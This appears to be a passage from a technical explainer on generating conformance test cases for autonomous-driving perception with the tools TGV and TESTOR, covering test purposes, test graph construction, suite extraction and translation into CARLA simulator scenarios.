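However, the parallel arrangement sacrifices completeness. This is harmless for the cipher, which has only one correct output for each set of inputs. But if a system may choose between outputs, the test could fail it for a correct but unwanted output, as with controller A.

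Calamé also warned in 2005 that a TGV purpose may implicitly accept any sequence that it does not explicitly refuse. A refusal can also fail unnoticed if it gets the action's name wrong. In one of his examples, the purpose refuses an action called "abc_d", but the system's action is called "abc d", with a space, so he has to rename it before the refusal can work. A misspelt target action would make the purpose impossible to fulfil, and the tester would notice that no tests came out, but a misspelt refusal still produces tests, including ones that the tester meant to exclude. LNT offers some protection, because its compiler rejects an obstacle name that the model does not define.

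### What a purpose cannot express

A test purpose can only select behaviour that the model already contains. For example, the model allows no collisions in the configuration where the ego vehicle stands still. "Collision with the pedestrian" is still a valid purpose for that configuration, because its own automaton has a path to an accepting state, but TESTOR would return an empty graph and no test cases.

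A test purpose does not rank the runs it accepts. The COLLISION action contains the obstacle's name but not the speed or angle of the impact, so a slight bump and a fatal crash both fulfil the purpose. Horel and colleagues planned to add thresholds for near misses and rules for traffic signs to the model, so that testers could select scenarios by how critical they are.

A purpose can measure time only in ticks, not seconds. For example, it can require a collision within five ticks by using a separate state for each tick. *Off-line test selection with test purposes for non-deterministic timed automata* (2012) applies test purposes to models with clocks, which restrict when an action may happen. Runs that satisfy the purpose receive a pass there too. The method is designed to avoid runs that can no longer satisfy the purpose, or at least to detect them and give an inconclusive verdict.

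Calculating probabilities requires a separate analysis. In *Assessing Test Scenarios for Autonomous Driving Using Probabilistic Model Checking*, Horel, Ledent and colleagues (2025) compare scenario variants by their duration and by the probabilities of a collision and of an arrival. They derive the scenarios from situations common in accident statistics, and calculate the measures by checking temporal-logic properties on a probabilistic model. They aim to help testers choose scenarios that offer good coverage for the resources needed to run them.

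Unlike a test purpose, a temporal-logic requirement, such as those the researchers checked on their models, concerns all runs. For example, a single run with a collision violates the requirement "the car never hits the pedestrian". The purpose "collision with the pedestrian" selects exactly the runs that violate this requirement. A model checker can stop at the first violation, whereas a test generator can derive tests for all the ways the collision can happen. Marsso and colleagues planned to investigate how to derive purposes automatically from temporal-logic properties. Horel and colleagues suggest that testers could formalise safety requirements from standards such as ISO 26262, which covers the functional safety of road vehicles, as test purposes. Testers would first have to turn a requirement that something must never happen into a description of a situation in which it might happen.

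## How does the generator turn a model and a test purpose into test cases?

The generator explores the model and the test purpose together, keeps the part of the model from which the purpose can still be fulfilled, and divides that part into test cases. TESTOR follows the same steps as the older tool TGV and adds one optional reduction. An invented street crossing, much simpler than the configurations of Horel and colleagues, can illustrate every step.

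### A crossing with four runs

A car drives along a street of four cells. It starts in cell 1 and makes one move per round, so it reaches cell 4 after three rounds. A pedestrian waits on the kerb beside cell 3. In each round the pedestrian goes first and either stays or takes one step. The first step leads into cell 3, the second to the far kerb, and the pedestrian never turns back. As in the perception model, the car may enter an occupied cell but the pedestrian may not. If the car does, it causes a collision and the run ends.

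The car enters cell 3 in the second round, so the pedestrian's first two decisions determine the outcome.

| Round 1 | Round 2 | Pedestrian when the car enters cell 3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | near kerb | arrival |
| stay | step | on the road | collision |
| step | stay | on the road | collision |
| step | step | far kerb | arrival |

The pedestrian has no choice in the third round. They cannot step forward if they are at the near kerb, because the car is in cell 3, and they have already finished crossing if they are at the far kerb.

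The crossing's transition system has 22 states and 22 transitions. The listing shows the first twelve states. The pedestrian's moves are labeled "stay" and "step", and the car's are labeled "car".

```
 0   near kerb, car in cell 1     stay → 1       step → 2
 1   near kerb, car in cell 1     car → 3
 2   on the road, car in cell 1   car → 4
 3   near kerb, car in cell 2     TICK → 5
 4   on the road, car in cell 2   TICK → 6
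 5   near kerb, car in cell 2     stay → 10      step → 7
 6   on the road, car in cell 2   stay → 7       step → 11
 7   on the road, car in cell 2   car → 8
 8   on the road, car in cell 3   COLLISION → 9
 9   stopped
10   near kerb, car in cell 2     car, TICK, stay, car, ARRIVAL
11   far kerb, car in cell 2      car, TICK, stay, car, ARRIVAL
```

States with the same positions, such as 0 and 1, differ in what has to happen next. States 10 and 11 each begin a fixed series of five actions that ends in an arrival. The listing omits the ten states along these series. Both collision runs pass through state 7 because the model does not record when the pedestrian stepped onto the road.

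The moves are inputs, and TICK, COLLISION and ARRIVAL are outputs. The model also has an internal action, not shown in the listing, in which the map manager sends the new grid to the other processes after each move of the pedestrian.

### Following the model and the purpose together

The test purpose is again "collision with the pedestrian", with its two states now called "before" and "after". The generator first combines it with the model into a synchronous product, whose states are pairs of a model state and a purpose state. The pair moves only when both automata can perform the same action:

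(p, q) —a→ (p′, q′)  ⇔  p —a→ p′ in the model and q —a→ q′ in the purpose

The crossing starts in the pair (0, before). The moves and ticks change only the first half of the pair. COLLISION then leads from (8, before) to (9, after), which the generator marks as accepting. In the two arrival runs, the second half is still "before" when the model stops.

Here the product is no larger than the model, because the model state already determines the purpose state. This does not hold for the earlier purpose, in which the LiDAR has to perceive the pedestrian before the car hits them. Two runs can bring the actors to the same positions even though the LiDAR has perceived the pedestrian in only one. The product then contains two copies of that model state, one paired with "start" and one with "seen", and only the second copy may lead to acceptance.

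The number of pairs can't exceed the number of model states multiplied by the number of purpose states. For the crossroads model with 4,860 states and the two-state collision purpose, the limit is 9,720. The generator constructs only the pairs that a run can reach.

### Marking silence and removing internal actions

A test case can contain only actions that the tester can send or observe, so the generator must remove internal actions. Before removing them, it must find and mark where they leave the system silent. Without these marks, it would have to treat every silence as correct or every silence as an error.

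TESTOR begins with a reduction called τ-compression. It merges each group of states that internal actions connect in a loop into a single state, and gives that state a loop labelled δ, the special output for silence. Every run of the driving model ends in a loop of this kind, because Marsso and colleagues let the process repeat an internal action forever after a collision or an arrival. They label this a livelock in their code. To a tester, it looks the same as a simulation that has stopped.

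In the crossing, state 9 and the ends of the two arrival runs get a δ-loop for this reason. States 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7 also get one, because the model waits there for somebody to move. States 3, 4 and 8 do not, because an output is due. So if the simulator stays silent in state 8, when the car has just driven into the pedestrian, the tester can recognise the silence as an error.

The remaining internal actions no longer form loops. A step called τ-closure removes every series of internal actions that leads to a visible action and keeps the visible action. In the crossing, "stay, send the grid, car" becomes "stay, car".

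Between these two steps, TESTOR can apply τ-confluence reduction, which TGV lacks. This reduction gives priority to internal actions whose order does not affect the visible behaviour, so the generator does not have to explore all the alternatives. For example, ten independent internal actions can happen in 3,628,800 orders, which together pass through 1,024 states. A single order passes through only eleven of those states and leads to the same result.

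These reductions take time and memory even when there is nothing to reduce, so TESTOR skips them if the product contains no internal actions. When Marsso and colleagues forced TESTOR to run them anyway on a protocol that keeps processor caches consistent, extracting a test case took twice as long and used three times as much memory.

Before generating test cases from the driving models, Horel and colleagues hide actions that helped them validate the models but are irrelevant to the tests, such as the map broadcasts, and reduce the models.

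### When one observation fits several states

Even without internal actions, the tester may not know which state the system is in. Suppose the crossing model recorded only that the pedestrian had taken their turn, not what they did. After the first turn, the model could be in state 1 or 2. After the second, it could be in state 7, 10 or 11. The car then enters cell 3, and the next output may be a collision or a tick.

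To account for this uncertainty, the generator determinises the graph using the standard subset construction, in which each new state is the set of all old states that fit the observations so far. A set allows every output that at least one of its members allows. In this variant of the crossing, the set reached after the car's second move allows both TICK and COLLISION. Without this step, the generator might follow the path through state 7 and treat a collision as the only allowed next output. The resulting test would fail a simulator that correctly produced a tick.

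The published driving model avoids this uncertainty because every report of a move includes the actor's old and new positions. In the original crossing, "stay" and "step" are likewise different actions, and each set corresponds to just one state of the listing.

Determinisation potentially requires more computation than any other step. A graph with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states, which is more than four million for the 22 states of the crossing. Jéron and Morel say that TGV's other steps take time proportional to the size of the graph, while determinisation can make the graph exponentially larger. TGV constructs only the sets it needs. They report that this let it handle specifications with many internal actions, for which methods that first generate the complete graph could not complete determinisation.

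### Finding the states that can still lead to a collision

The generator now has a graph of everything a tester could observe, with the accepting states marked. It next has to find every state from which a path leads to an accepting state. The literature calls this set L2A, for "lead to accept".

TGV finds the set with a depth-first search, which follows one path as far as possible before turning back to try another. In the crossing, the search could go like this:

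1. From state 0 it takes "stay" and continues through states 1 and 3 to state 5.
2. There it tries "stay" again, which leads to state 10 and then to an arrival. It has found no accepting state, so it deletes this "stay" on the way back.
3. It tries "step" from state 5 and reaches the collision through states 7 and 8. States 8, 7, 5, 3, 1 and 0 therefore all belong to the set.
4. Back at state 0, it takes "step" and continues through states 2 and 4 to state 6.
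5. From state 6, "stay" leads to state 7, which is already in the set, so states 6, 4 and 2 belong to it too. "Step" leads to state 11 and an arrival, and the search deletes it.

Loops make this harder, because the search may return to a state before it has determined whether that state can reach acceptance. Jéron and Morel solve this problem by adapting Robert Tarjan's 1972 algorithm, which divides a graph into strongly connected components, the largest groups of states that can all reach one another. If one state in a group can reach acceptance, they all can, so the search has to determine this only once per group. The search examines each transition once.

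### The complete test graph

The deletions in steps 2 and 5 were possible because "stay" and "step" are inputs. A tester who wants a collision can simply decide not to send an input that rules it out, but has no such control over outputs. The rules for the complete test graph therefore treat the two differently. They apply to every transition that starts in a state from which acceptance is still possible:

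| Transition | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Input or output after which acceptance is still possible | The generator keeps it. |
| Input after which acceptance is impossible | The generator deletes it. |
| Output or silence after which acceptance is impossible | The generator keeps it and ends the test there with the verdict inconclusive. |
| Output or silence that the model does not allow at this point | The test ends with the verdict fail. |

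Accepting states receive the verdict pass. Calamé notes that TGV does not draw the fail transitions, because there would be too many. Anything missing from the graph counts as a failure.

For the crossing, the complete test graph has ten states and, apart from the loops for silence, ten transitions:

```
0   stay → 1      step → 2
1   car → 3
2   car → 4
3   TICK → 5
4   TICK → 6
5   step → 7
6   stay → 7
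7   car → 8
8   COLLISION → 9 (pass)
```

The two arrival runs are gone, along with 12 of the 22 states. A larger model can shrink much more. Horel and colleagues' crossroads model has 4,860 states, but its complete test graph for a collision with the pedestrian has only 177.

No output in the crossing leads to an inconclusive verdict. In the earlier braking example, immediate braking does, so the generator keeps that transition.

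### Choosing what the tester does

The complete test graph still leaves the tester with choices. In state 0, for example, the tester could make the pedestrian either stay or step. A test case must be controllable, which means that each state allows the tester only one action, either sending one particular input or waiting and accepting any output.

For the crossing, the first choice is the only one between two moves. Once the pedestrian has stayed in round 1, they have to step in round 2, and once they have stepped, they have to stay. Two test cases therefore remain:

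```
A:  stay, car, TICK, step, car, COLLISION → pass
B:  step, car, TICK, stay, car, COLLISION → pass
```

A second kind of conflict arises in states where somebody has to move, because the loops for silence also let the tester wait there and observe that nothing happens. According to Calamé, TGV normally removes these loops when it selects a single test case.

To select a test case, TGV searches the complete test graph backwards from the pass states. When it first reaches a state, it keeps the transition by which it arrived and deletes any that conflict with it. For example, it might go from the collision through states 7, 5, 3 and 1 to state 0. It would then keep "stay" and delete "step". States 2, 4 and 6 would no longer be reachable from the start, so it would discard them too, leaving test case A. If it had gone through state 6 first, it would have produced test case B.

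Jéron and Morel also describe a faster version that resolves some conflicts during the forward search. As soon as that search finds a collision through "stay", it can delete "step" from state 0 without exploring the states "step" leads to. Some conflicts can remain in graphs with loops, so the algorithm still needs the backward search.

TGV originally removed all loops from its test cases so that every test would end. Its developers later allowed loops, after seeing that practitioners and standardised test suites used them. A test with a loop needs an overall time limit.

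How much a single test case leaves out depends on the graph. In the crossing, it omits one of two possibilities. Calamé's much larger case study had a complete test graph of 29,612 states and 92,888 transitions. From this graph, TGV selected single test cases with 178, 70 or 51 states, depending on which actions Calamé set it to favor. These settings did not change the complete graph.

### Finding a test case with Boolean equations

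A generator that needs only one test case can avoid constructing the complete test graph. TESTOR works on the fly, which means that it computes states only when it needs them. It translates the question of whether a state can reach acceptance into a system of equations whose variables are either true or false. Each state q has a variable X_q, which is true if q is accepting or if the variable of at least one of its successors is true:

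X_q = (q is accepting) ∨ X_q′ ∨ X_q″ ∨ …

Here q′, q″ and so on are the successors of q, and ∨ means "or". For the crossing, leaving out the loops for silence, the equations are:

```
X0 = X1 ∨ X2
X1 = X3        X3 = X5        X5 = X10 ∨ X7
X2 = X4        X4 = X6        X6 = X7 ∨ X11
X7 = X8        X8 = X9        X9 = true
X10 = false    X11 = false
```

State 10 leads to an arrival, after which there can only be silence. The final state's only transition is a δ-loop, so its equation is X = X, which holds whether X is true or false. TESTOR uses the smallest solution, in which a variable is true only if the equations require it to be. The final state's variable is therefore false, and so is X10. With the largest solution, endless silence after an arrival would count as a way to reach a collision.

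To compute X0, the solver first evaluates X1, which leads to X3 and X5. If it evaluates X10 next, the result is false, so it moves on to X7, which leads through X8 to X9 and is true. X0 is therefore true, and the solver stops without computing X2, X4, X6 or X11. In this small example, it skips nine of the 22 states.

Besides the value of X0, the solver returns the reason for it, called a witness. This is the chain of variables that made X0 true: X0, X1, X3, X5, X7, X8, X9. Each link in the chain corresponds to a transition, so the witness is also a path to the collision:

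stay → car → TICK → step → car → COLLISION

TESTOR adds this path to the test case and then checks every transition on it. An input needs no further work, because the tester controls whether to send it. For an output, TESTOR also adds any other output the system could produce at that point and runs the solver on the state it leads to. If that state can still reach acceptance, TESTOR adds its witness to the test case as well. Otherwise, the new branch ends with an inconclusive verdict.

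States 3 and 8 of the crossing each allow only one output, so the first witness is the whole test case. For the braking controller, the first witness is "obstacle, warn, brake". At "warn", TESTOR finds that the controller could also brake immediately and adds this as an inconclusive branch.

A large test case may require many calls to the solver, but the solver stores every variable it has computed, so all the calls together take time proportional to the size of the graph. By default it searches depth-first, which saves memory because it can store the states without the transitions between them. It can also search breadth-first, examining all nearby states before more distant ones. This takes more time and memory but finds the shortest witnesses, and so produces smaller test cases.

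Marsso and colleagues compared TESTOR with TGV on thousands of models. Both tools produced equivalent complete test graphs, which is good evidence that the new implementation follows the old theory. Individual test cases sometimes differed, as A and B do, because there is more than one correct way to choose between inputs. The table shows some of their measurements.

| Example | Test case, TESTOR | Test case, TGV | Complete graph, TESTOR | Complete graph, TGV |
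|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnergyBus, a boot sequence | 3 s, 81 MB | 2 s, 137 MB | 182 s, 181 MB | 52 s, 858 MB |
| Cache protocol, "UniqueDirty" | 45 s, 121 MB | 75 s, 159 MB | 346 s, 451 MB | 3,047 s, 643 MB |
| Cache protocol, "SharedDirty" | 384 s, 510 MB | 3,821 s, 746 MB | 342 s, 529 MB | 3,920 s, 746 MB |
| DES cipher, PURPOSE2 | 27,344 s, 332 MB | 24 s, 6,177 MB | 27 s, 86 MB | 24 s, 6,176 MB |

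TESTOR used less memory in every row, but neither tool was always faster. Working on the fly does not always save time, as TESTOR's two times for the cipher show. Among the 1,005 automatically generated examples with the largest models, TESTOR on average used 1.4 times less memory than TGV to generate the complete graph, but took 3.5 times as long.

### Extracting a whole suite

A single collision scenario is of limited use for testing a car, so the driving pipeline extracts a set of test cases from the complete test graph. The method, from *Automated Transition Coverage in Behavioural Conformance Testing* (Marsso, Mateescu and Serwe, 2020), aims to include every transition of the graph in at least one test case.

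Running TGV repeatedly with different preferences would not always achieve this. TGV requires a test case to be a subgraph of the complete test graph, so it has to settle each choice between inputs once per state. If a test returns to the same state later, the tester must send the same input again. Marsso and colleagues show the consequence with an example that TGV's makers had used. The relevant part has three states, here called S, T and U, and the tester can send the inputs a and b:

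```
S:   a → T         b → U
T:   y → S         x → inconclusive
U:   z → pass      y → S
```

If the tester always sends *a* in state S, the system either returns to S with the output *y* or ends the test inconclusively with *x*. This test can never pass, so it is not a valid test case. The tester must therefore always send *b*, and no test case visits state T, although a tester could send *a* once and *b* the next time.

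The new method allows this by giving the test case two copies of S. In the first copy the tester sends a, and in the second b. To find such test cases, it repeats the following steps for as long as some transition of the complete test graph does not appear in any test case:

1. It chooses a missing transition, for example a from state S to state T.
2. It extracts a test case that starts at the end of this transition, in state T.
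3. It puts the missing transition in front, preceded by a path from the initial state to S, and copies the states on this path so that the tester can make different choices there.
4. If the system could produce other outputs along the added path, it extends the test case to deal with them.

In the crossing, suppose the first test case is A, which does not contain the transition "step" from state 0 to state 2. The method extracts a test case starting at state 2, "car, TICK, stay, car, COLLISION", and puts "step" in front to get B. Each test case contains six of the ten transitions, and they share the last two, so together they contain all ten and the extraction stops.

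The method can ensure that the tester tries every input in the graph, but it can't ensure that the system produces every output. If a conforming system never produces an output that the model allows, that output appears in the test suite but never in a run, however often the tester repeats the tests.

### Why the driving test cases are plain sequences

In general, a test case is a branching graph, because the tester has to handle different outputs. But the test cases that Horel and colleagues generated for driving are all simple sequences of actions because, as they explain, no state of their models can produce two different outputs.

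A controllable test case never branches because of how the actions are divided into inputs and outputs. The moves of every actor, including the ego vehicle, are inputs, so the tester decides everything uncertain in the model, such as whether the pedestrian pauses or which way they walk. Once the actors have moved, the model determines what follows. In state 8 of the crossing, the only possible output is a collision, and in state 3 it is a tick. The test case sends one input at a time and, when it waits, has only one output to wait for.

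Such a test case also cannot contain an inconclusive branch, because that would require a second output that leads away from the target. Under the theory, the verdict is fail if the simulator produces anything other than the expected output.

If the simulator controlled the pedestrian, "stay" and "step" would be outputs, and the tester would control only the car. The complete test graph of the crossing would then already be controllable, apart from the loops for silence, so one branching test case would replace A and B. It would have to cover all four combinations of the pedestrian's moves. Two would lead to a collision and a pass, and the other two would end inconclusively in the second round, as soon as the pedestrian made the move that rules out a collision. The tester would have to repeat the test until the pedestrian happened to get in the way, whereas with the pedestrian's moves as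 inputs, each test case fixes them in advance.

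## How does a test case become a scenario that a simulator can run?

A driving test case is a list of moves and ticks on a grid. The simulator CARLA needs positions in metres, vehicles with engines and steering, and a program that controls them many times a second. To convert the test case into a scenario CARLA can run, Horel and colleagues write it out as text, extract the actors' starting positions and moves from the text, and build a behaviour tree that moves the actors in the simulator.

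### From a list of actions to a tree

Each driving test case is a plain sequence, so the text file has one action per line. It ends with the line PASS, which represents the accepting state. The last three rounds of the collision run at the crossroads would look roughly like this, with simplified labels and without the car in front:

```
PEDESTRIAN_MOVE   3,3 → 4,3
CAR_MOVE          6,9 → 6,7
TICK
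PEDESTRIAN_MOVE   4,3 → 5,3
CAR_MOVE          6,7 → 6,5
TICK
PEDESTRIAN_MOVE   5,3 → 6,3
CAR_MOVE          6,5 → 6,3
COLLISION PEDESTRIAN
PASS
```

A shell script then reads this file line by line and produces a second file in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The JSON file first declares the actors, with their starting positions and orientations, and then lists their moves. The collision is an output that should happen when the car reaches the pedestrian, so the script does not turn it into a command.

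Finally, a Python program reads the JSON file and builds the behaviour tree from the ready-made commands of ScenarioRunner, the CARLA module that executes scenarios. (Horel and colleagues had to extend the module for this.) The program traverses the tree and sends CARLA the command attached to each node. The ten lines above give this tree:

```
sequence
├── parallel
│   ├── pedestrian: go to 4,3
│   └── car: go to 6,7
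├── parallel
│   ├── pedestrian: go to 5,3
│   └── car: go to 6,5
└── parallel
    ├── pedestrian: go to 6,3
    └── car: go to 6,3
```

A sequence node runs its children one after another, and a parallel node runs them at the same time. Each round of the model becomes one parallel node. The ticks determine where one parallel node ends and the next begins, but they do not appear in the tree.

The files are short, averaging 82 lines of JSON per scenario for collisions at the T-crossing. The longest average is 272 lines, for collisions with a pedestrian at the crossroads with random moves. These averages are the published totals divided by the number of scenarios.

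The order of moves within a round affects a parallel node only in the last round. In the example test case that Horel and colleagues print, the car moves first in each round, so the collision ends the run before anyone else can move. The last parallel node shown therefore contains only the car, and the pedestrian has no command while the car covers the final stretch. In the model that Marsso and colleagues published, the ego vehicle moves last, so the final node also includes the other actors' moves.

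Behaviour trees can contain conditions, such as "if the car ahead brakes, slow down", as well as a list of actions to replay. *A Driver-Vehicle Model* (2022) uses such trees to simulate vehicles that pursue goals set by the tester and interact with other traffic. It argues that the existing languages for describing scenarios lack the features to control a simulation precisely and reliably. The trees of Horel and colleagues contain no such conditional reactions, so the pedestrian does not wait if the ego vehicle is late, except where the tree itself synchronises the actors.

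That depends on when a parallel node counts as finished, because the sequence node starts the next round only then. If the parallel node waits for every actor, a car that reaches its target early has to stop or coast until the pedestrian reaches its own. If the parallel node ends as soon as one actor arrives, the slower actor never completes its move. The translator can avoid both problems by choosing speeds that make all actors arrive at the same time.

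### From cells to continuous motion

The scheduler lets all the actors move at once, but their paths on the grid still have corners. The model doesn't restrict how a car turns, so a car can drive straight ahead in one round and diagonally in the next, which a real car could do only by turning on the spot.

When Horel and colleagues added lane changes and turns at junctions, they therefore replaced the grid moves with waypoints, which are points on the road that an actor has to pass through. A controller calculates the motion between them. Suppose each cell is a square with sides of s metres, a tick lasts T seconds, and an actor crosses n cells in a straight move. A simple conversion would be:

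waypoint = corner of the map + s × (column + ½, row + ½)

target speed = n × s / T

The first formula puts the waypoint at the centre of the cell. The second gives the speed at which the actor reaches it just as the round ends. Diagonal moves need a different speed because they always cross one cell and cover √2 × s, or about 1.41 × s. A car that normally crosses two cells per round would have to slow down by 29 per cent for a diagonal lane change, and one that normally crosses a single cell would have to speed up by 41 per cent.

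The controllers are of the PID type, short for "proportional-integral-derivative", a standard method in engineering for keeping a quantity close to a target. At every simulation step, a PID controller measures the error e, which is the target minus the actual value, and calculates a correction u:

u = K_p × e + K_i × (sum of all errors so far × Δt) + K_d × (change in e since the last step / Δt)

Δt is the length of a simulation step, and the three constants K weight the terms. The proportional term responds to the present error. The integral term grows while an error persists, so it can compensate for a steady disturbance such as a slope. The derivative term weakens the correction when the error is already shrinking fast, which helps prevent overshooting.

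Suppose a car should drive at 7 m/s but is moving at 5 m/s, so the error is 2. One step (0.05 seconds) earlier, the error was 2.1, and the accumulated error is 1.5. With K_p = 0.2, K_i = 0.05 and K_d = 0.01, the correction is 0.4 + 0.075 − 0.02 = 0.455, so the controller opens the throttle to about 46 per cent. At the next step it measures the speed again and recalculates. A second controller can steer the car in the same way, using the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the next waypoint as its error.

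These calculations work properly only if the simulator and the controllers stay synchronised. Horel and colleagues ran CARLA on a laptop with a fixed simulated time step, and CARLA began each new step only after ScenarioRunner had completed its control loop. Without this synchronisation, a busy computer could delay the corrections, and the same tree could produce a different drive each time.

Smoothing changes the path, so an actor may cut a corner where it made a right-angle turn on the grid, and a collision in the model may become a near miss in the simulator.

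### What the model does not contain

The translation cannot take everything it needs from the test case, because the model leaves out much of what a simulator requires.

| What the simulator needs | What the model contains |
|---|---|
| Distances in metres | Numbers of cells |
| Time in seconds | Ticks |
| A particular vehicle or pedestrian figure, with its size and weight | A name such as "Other_car" or "Cyclist" |
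| An initial orientation for every actor | One of eight directions for each obstacle, but only a list of moves for the ego vehicle |
| Lanes, kerbs and the height of the road | A flat grid of free and occupied cells |
| Acceleration, braking and a turning circle | A fixed number of cells per move |

Some gaps are easy to fill, such as the ego vehicle's orientation, which can be taken from its first move. Others require a decision that affects the whole scenario, such as whether a free cell is road or pavement, which can only be determined from the simulator's map.

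Horel and colleagues do not give the size of a cell or the length of a tick. In the crossroads example, the ego vehicle crosses two cells per tick and the pedestrian crosses one, so the car moves at twice the pedestrian's speed whatever values are chosen. With cells of 3.5 metres and ticks of one second, the car drives at 25 km/h, but the pedestrian runs at nearly 13 km/h. Lengthening the ticks to 2.5 seconds slows the pedestrian to a normal walking speed of 5 km/h, but it also slows the car to 10 km/h.

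A car at 30 km/h is six times as fast as a pedestrian at 5 km/h, so if the pedestrian covers one cell per move, the car must cover six. The published code permits this for the ego vehicle, whose speed has no upper limit, but it limits all other actors to three cells per move. On the default ten-by-ten grid, a car covering six cells would also cross more than half the map in one move. A realistic ratio therefore requires a finer grid, which makes the model larger.

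### The work that remains manual

For each configuration, an engineer has to write the part of the formal model specific to it and set up the matching scene in CARLA by choosing a map and placing the actors on it. Horel and colleagues provide libraries of common parts for both steps. Their ten configurations needed only three maps, and eight of the configurations used the same crossroads.

This work does not grow with the number of test cases, because all test cases from one configuration can run in the same scene. But an error in the scene can affect all of them. If a building stands a few metres too far back in CARLA, the simulated LiDAR may detect a pedestrian whom the building hides in the model. The behaviour tree would still run without an error message, because it contains only moves.

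The translator also has to be rewritten for each simulator. In *Definition of Procedures of Scenario Management and Results Analysis*, Quintero, Bohn and colleagues describe a similar component that converts scenes and scenarios from other software into commands for Pro-SiVIC, another driving simulator. Their report comes from the PRISSMA project, and Horel and Mateescu are among its co-authors.

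### OpenDRIVE and OpenSCENARIO

A common file format would let one translator work with several simulators. In 2022, Horel and colleagues planned to extend their approach to two formats from ASAM, an industry standards organisation, and noted that the CARLA simulator already used both.

An ASAM OpenDRIVE file describes each road with a reference line, made up of straight sections, arcs and other curves, and specifies the lanes beside it, their widths and how they connect at junctions. The grid lacks this lane geometry. If a program could derive both the grid and the CARLA scene from one OpenDRIVE file, the two would be much more likely to match. Somebody would still have to decide how to divide a curved road into square cells.

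ASAM OpenSCENARIO describes what happens on the roads. In its XML version, a scenario has an initial state and a set of events, each with an action and a condition for starting it. The parts of the current translation have fairly direct counterparts:

| Current translation | Possible counterpart in OpenSCENARIO XML |
|---|---|
| CARLA map | A reference to an OpenDRIVE file |
| Starting positions and orientations | The initial state |
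| One actor's move | An event that sends the actor to a position or along a path |
| Parallel node | Several events with the same starting condition |
| Sequence node | Conditions that start each round when the previous one has ended |

The translator would still have to supply the metres and seconds, because OpenSCENARIO also needs real positions and speeds. *TSC2CARLA* (Borchers, Koopmann and colleagues, 2025) names the two ASAM formats as examples of formats for concrete scenarios, in which every parameter has a specific value. PRISSMA classes the generated test cases as concrete scenarios, but by the *TSC2CARLA* definition they become concrete only once the translator has fixed the scale in metres and seconds.

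OpenSCENARIO also has a version called DSL ("domain-specific language"), in which an engineer can state what must be true of a scenario without specifying every movement. Borchers and colleagues comment that the DSL only partly defines which runs count as examples of a given scenario, and that the details are not yet clear. This would be a serious problem if such a description replaced the LNT model, because a test generator needs to know exactly which behaviour the model allows. It matters less for exporting finished test cases, which already specify every move.

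According to PRISSMA's later account, the method still ends with behaviour trees for CARLA, and the last step still depends on the simulator. The same report describes MOSAR, a separate scenario database from the French research institute IRT SystemX that can produce OpenSCENARIO files. MOSAR stores scenarios at several levels of detail and can convert them into test cases for different simulators. One of these levels is concrete scenarios, so the generated test cases could be imported into MOSAR and then exported as OpenSCENARIO files. The import would need its own translator, but MOSAR could then export to each simulation format it supports.

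## How many scenarios does the method produce, and what do they cover?

Horel and colleagues generated 9,700 scenarios from their fourteen pairs of configuration and test purpose. The smallest suite has 3 scenarios (collisions with the other car on the highway) and the largest has 3,603 (arrivals in the near-miss configuration). Each suite covers every transition of its complete test graph, which is a weaker guarantee than covering every run in the graph. The guarantee also doesn't extend to roads, actors or weather that the models leave out.

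### The 2022 experiment

The table shows eight of the fourteen pairs. The other six gave between 55 and 981 scenarios each.

| Configuration | Purpose | Transitions in the complete test graph | Time for the graph | Scenarios | Time for the suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Collision with the other car | 118 | 3 s | 3 | 1 s |
| T-crossing | Collision with the other car | 64 | 3 s | 8 | 119 s |
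| Crossroads, fixed paths | Collision with the pedestrian | 338 | 3 s | 48 | 680 s |
| Highway | Arrival | 2,197 | 3 s | 312 | 4,341 s |
| Near miss | LiDAR | 4,459 | 3 s | 688 | 9,950 s |
| Immobile car | LiDAR | 10,210 | 4 s | 1,294 | 18,637 s |
| Crossroads, random moves, longer car journey | Collision with the pedestrian | 5,970 | 3 s | 1,668 | 24,128 s |
| Near miss | Arrival | 36,403 | 3 s | 3,603 | 50,400 s |

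TESTOR took three or four seconds to produce each complete test graph, whether the graph had 37 states or 16,385, so most of that time probably went into starting the tools. Extracting the fourteen suites took about 38 hours in total, including 14 hours for the largest, compared with about three hours for generating and minimising the ten models.

Extraction took about 14 seconds per test case for every pair except the highway collisions, so the total time depended on the number of test cases and very little on the size of the graph. One likely reason is that the extraction is largely a script that calls separate CADP programs, each of which takes time to start. Marsso and colleagues suggest extracting test cases from different graphs in parallel. With enough machines, all fourteen suites would be ready in 14 hours, the time needed for the longest one.

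Only 2,751 of the scenarios, or 28 per cent, end in a collision, and 2,440 of those come from a single configuration, the crossroads with random moves and the longer car journey. Another 3,986 end with the car's arrival, and 2,963 bring an obstacle right next to the car. Arrivals in the near-miss configuration may also involve a close encounter, because Horel and colleagues sent several obstacles across the car's path there. But the arrival purpose does not require one, so a run in which every obstacle pauses long enough to stay out of the way also counts.

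Many scenarios within a suite are also nearly the same. Two may differ only in whether a pedestrian pauses in the second or third round. The 3,603 arrival scenarios contain 836,030 transitions, while their graph has 36,403, so each transition appears about 23 times on average.

### Every transition is not every path

The complete test graph contains every run of the model that fulfils the test purpose, but Horel and colleagues' method guarantees only that each transition of the graph appears in at least one test case. This is weaker than the statement in their abstract that the test cases cover "all possible executions exercising a given feature".

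The difference shows up as soon as two choices follow each other. Suppose a pedestrian on the way to the road passes a large bin and then an advertising column, each on the left or on the right. Without the car's moves and the ticks, the graph is:

```
0   bin left → 1         bin right → 1
1   column left → 2      column right → 2
2   COLLISION → 3 (pass)
```

There are four paths to the collision: left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right. Two tests, left-left and right-right, together cover all five transitions. With ten such choices in a row, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, but two tests would still be enough to cover every transition.

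Suppose the bin hides a pedestrian who passes it on the left, and the column hides one who passes it on the right. The car's sensors can then detect the pedestrian at the column in left-left and at the bin in right-right. The pedestrian stays hidden until the last moment only in left-right, which neither of the two tests covers.

Transition coverage may not be enough, because the system's reaction may depend on earlier events as well as the model's current state. In state 1, the model no longer records how the pedestrian passed the bin. Perception software usually keeps a history, since it tracks objects from one measurement to the next, so it may react differently to two runs that are identical in the model from that point on.

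The extraction does not minimize the number of tests, so it might return three here. If the first is left-left, the next has to start with "bin right" but may pass the column on the left again, so a third test is needed to cover "column right". Which extra paths the suite includes is a matter of chance. In the earlier street-crossing example, the two criteria give the same tests because the graph has only two paths, each with transitions of its own.

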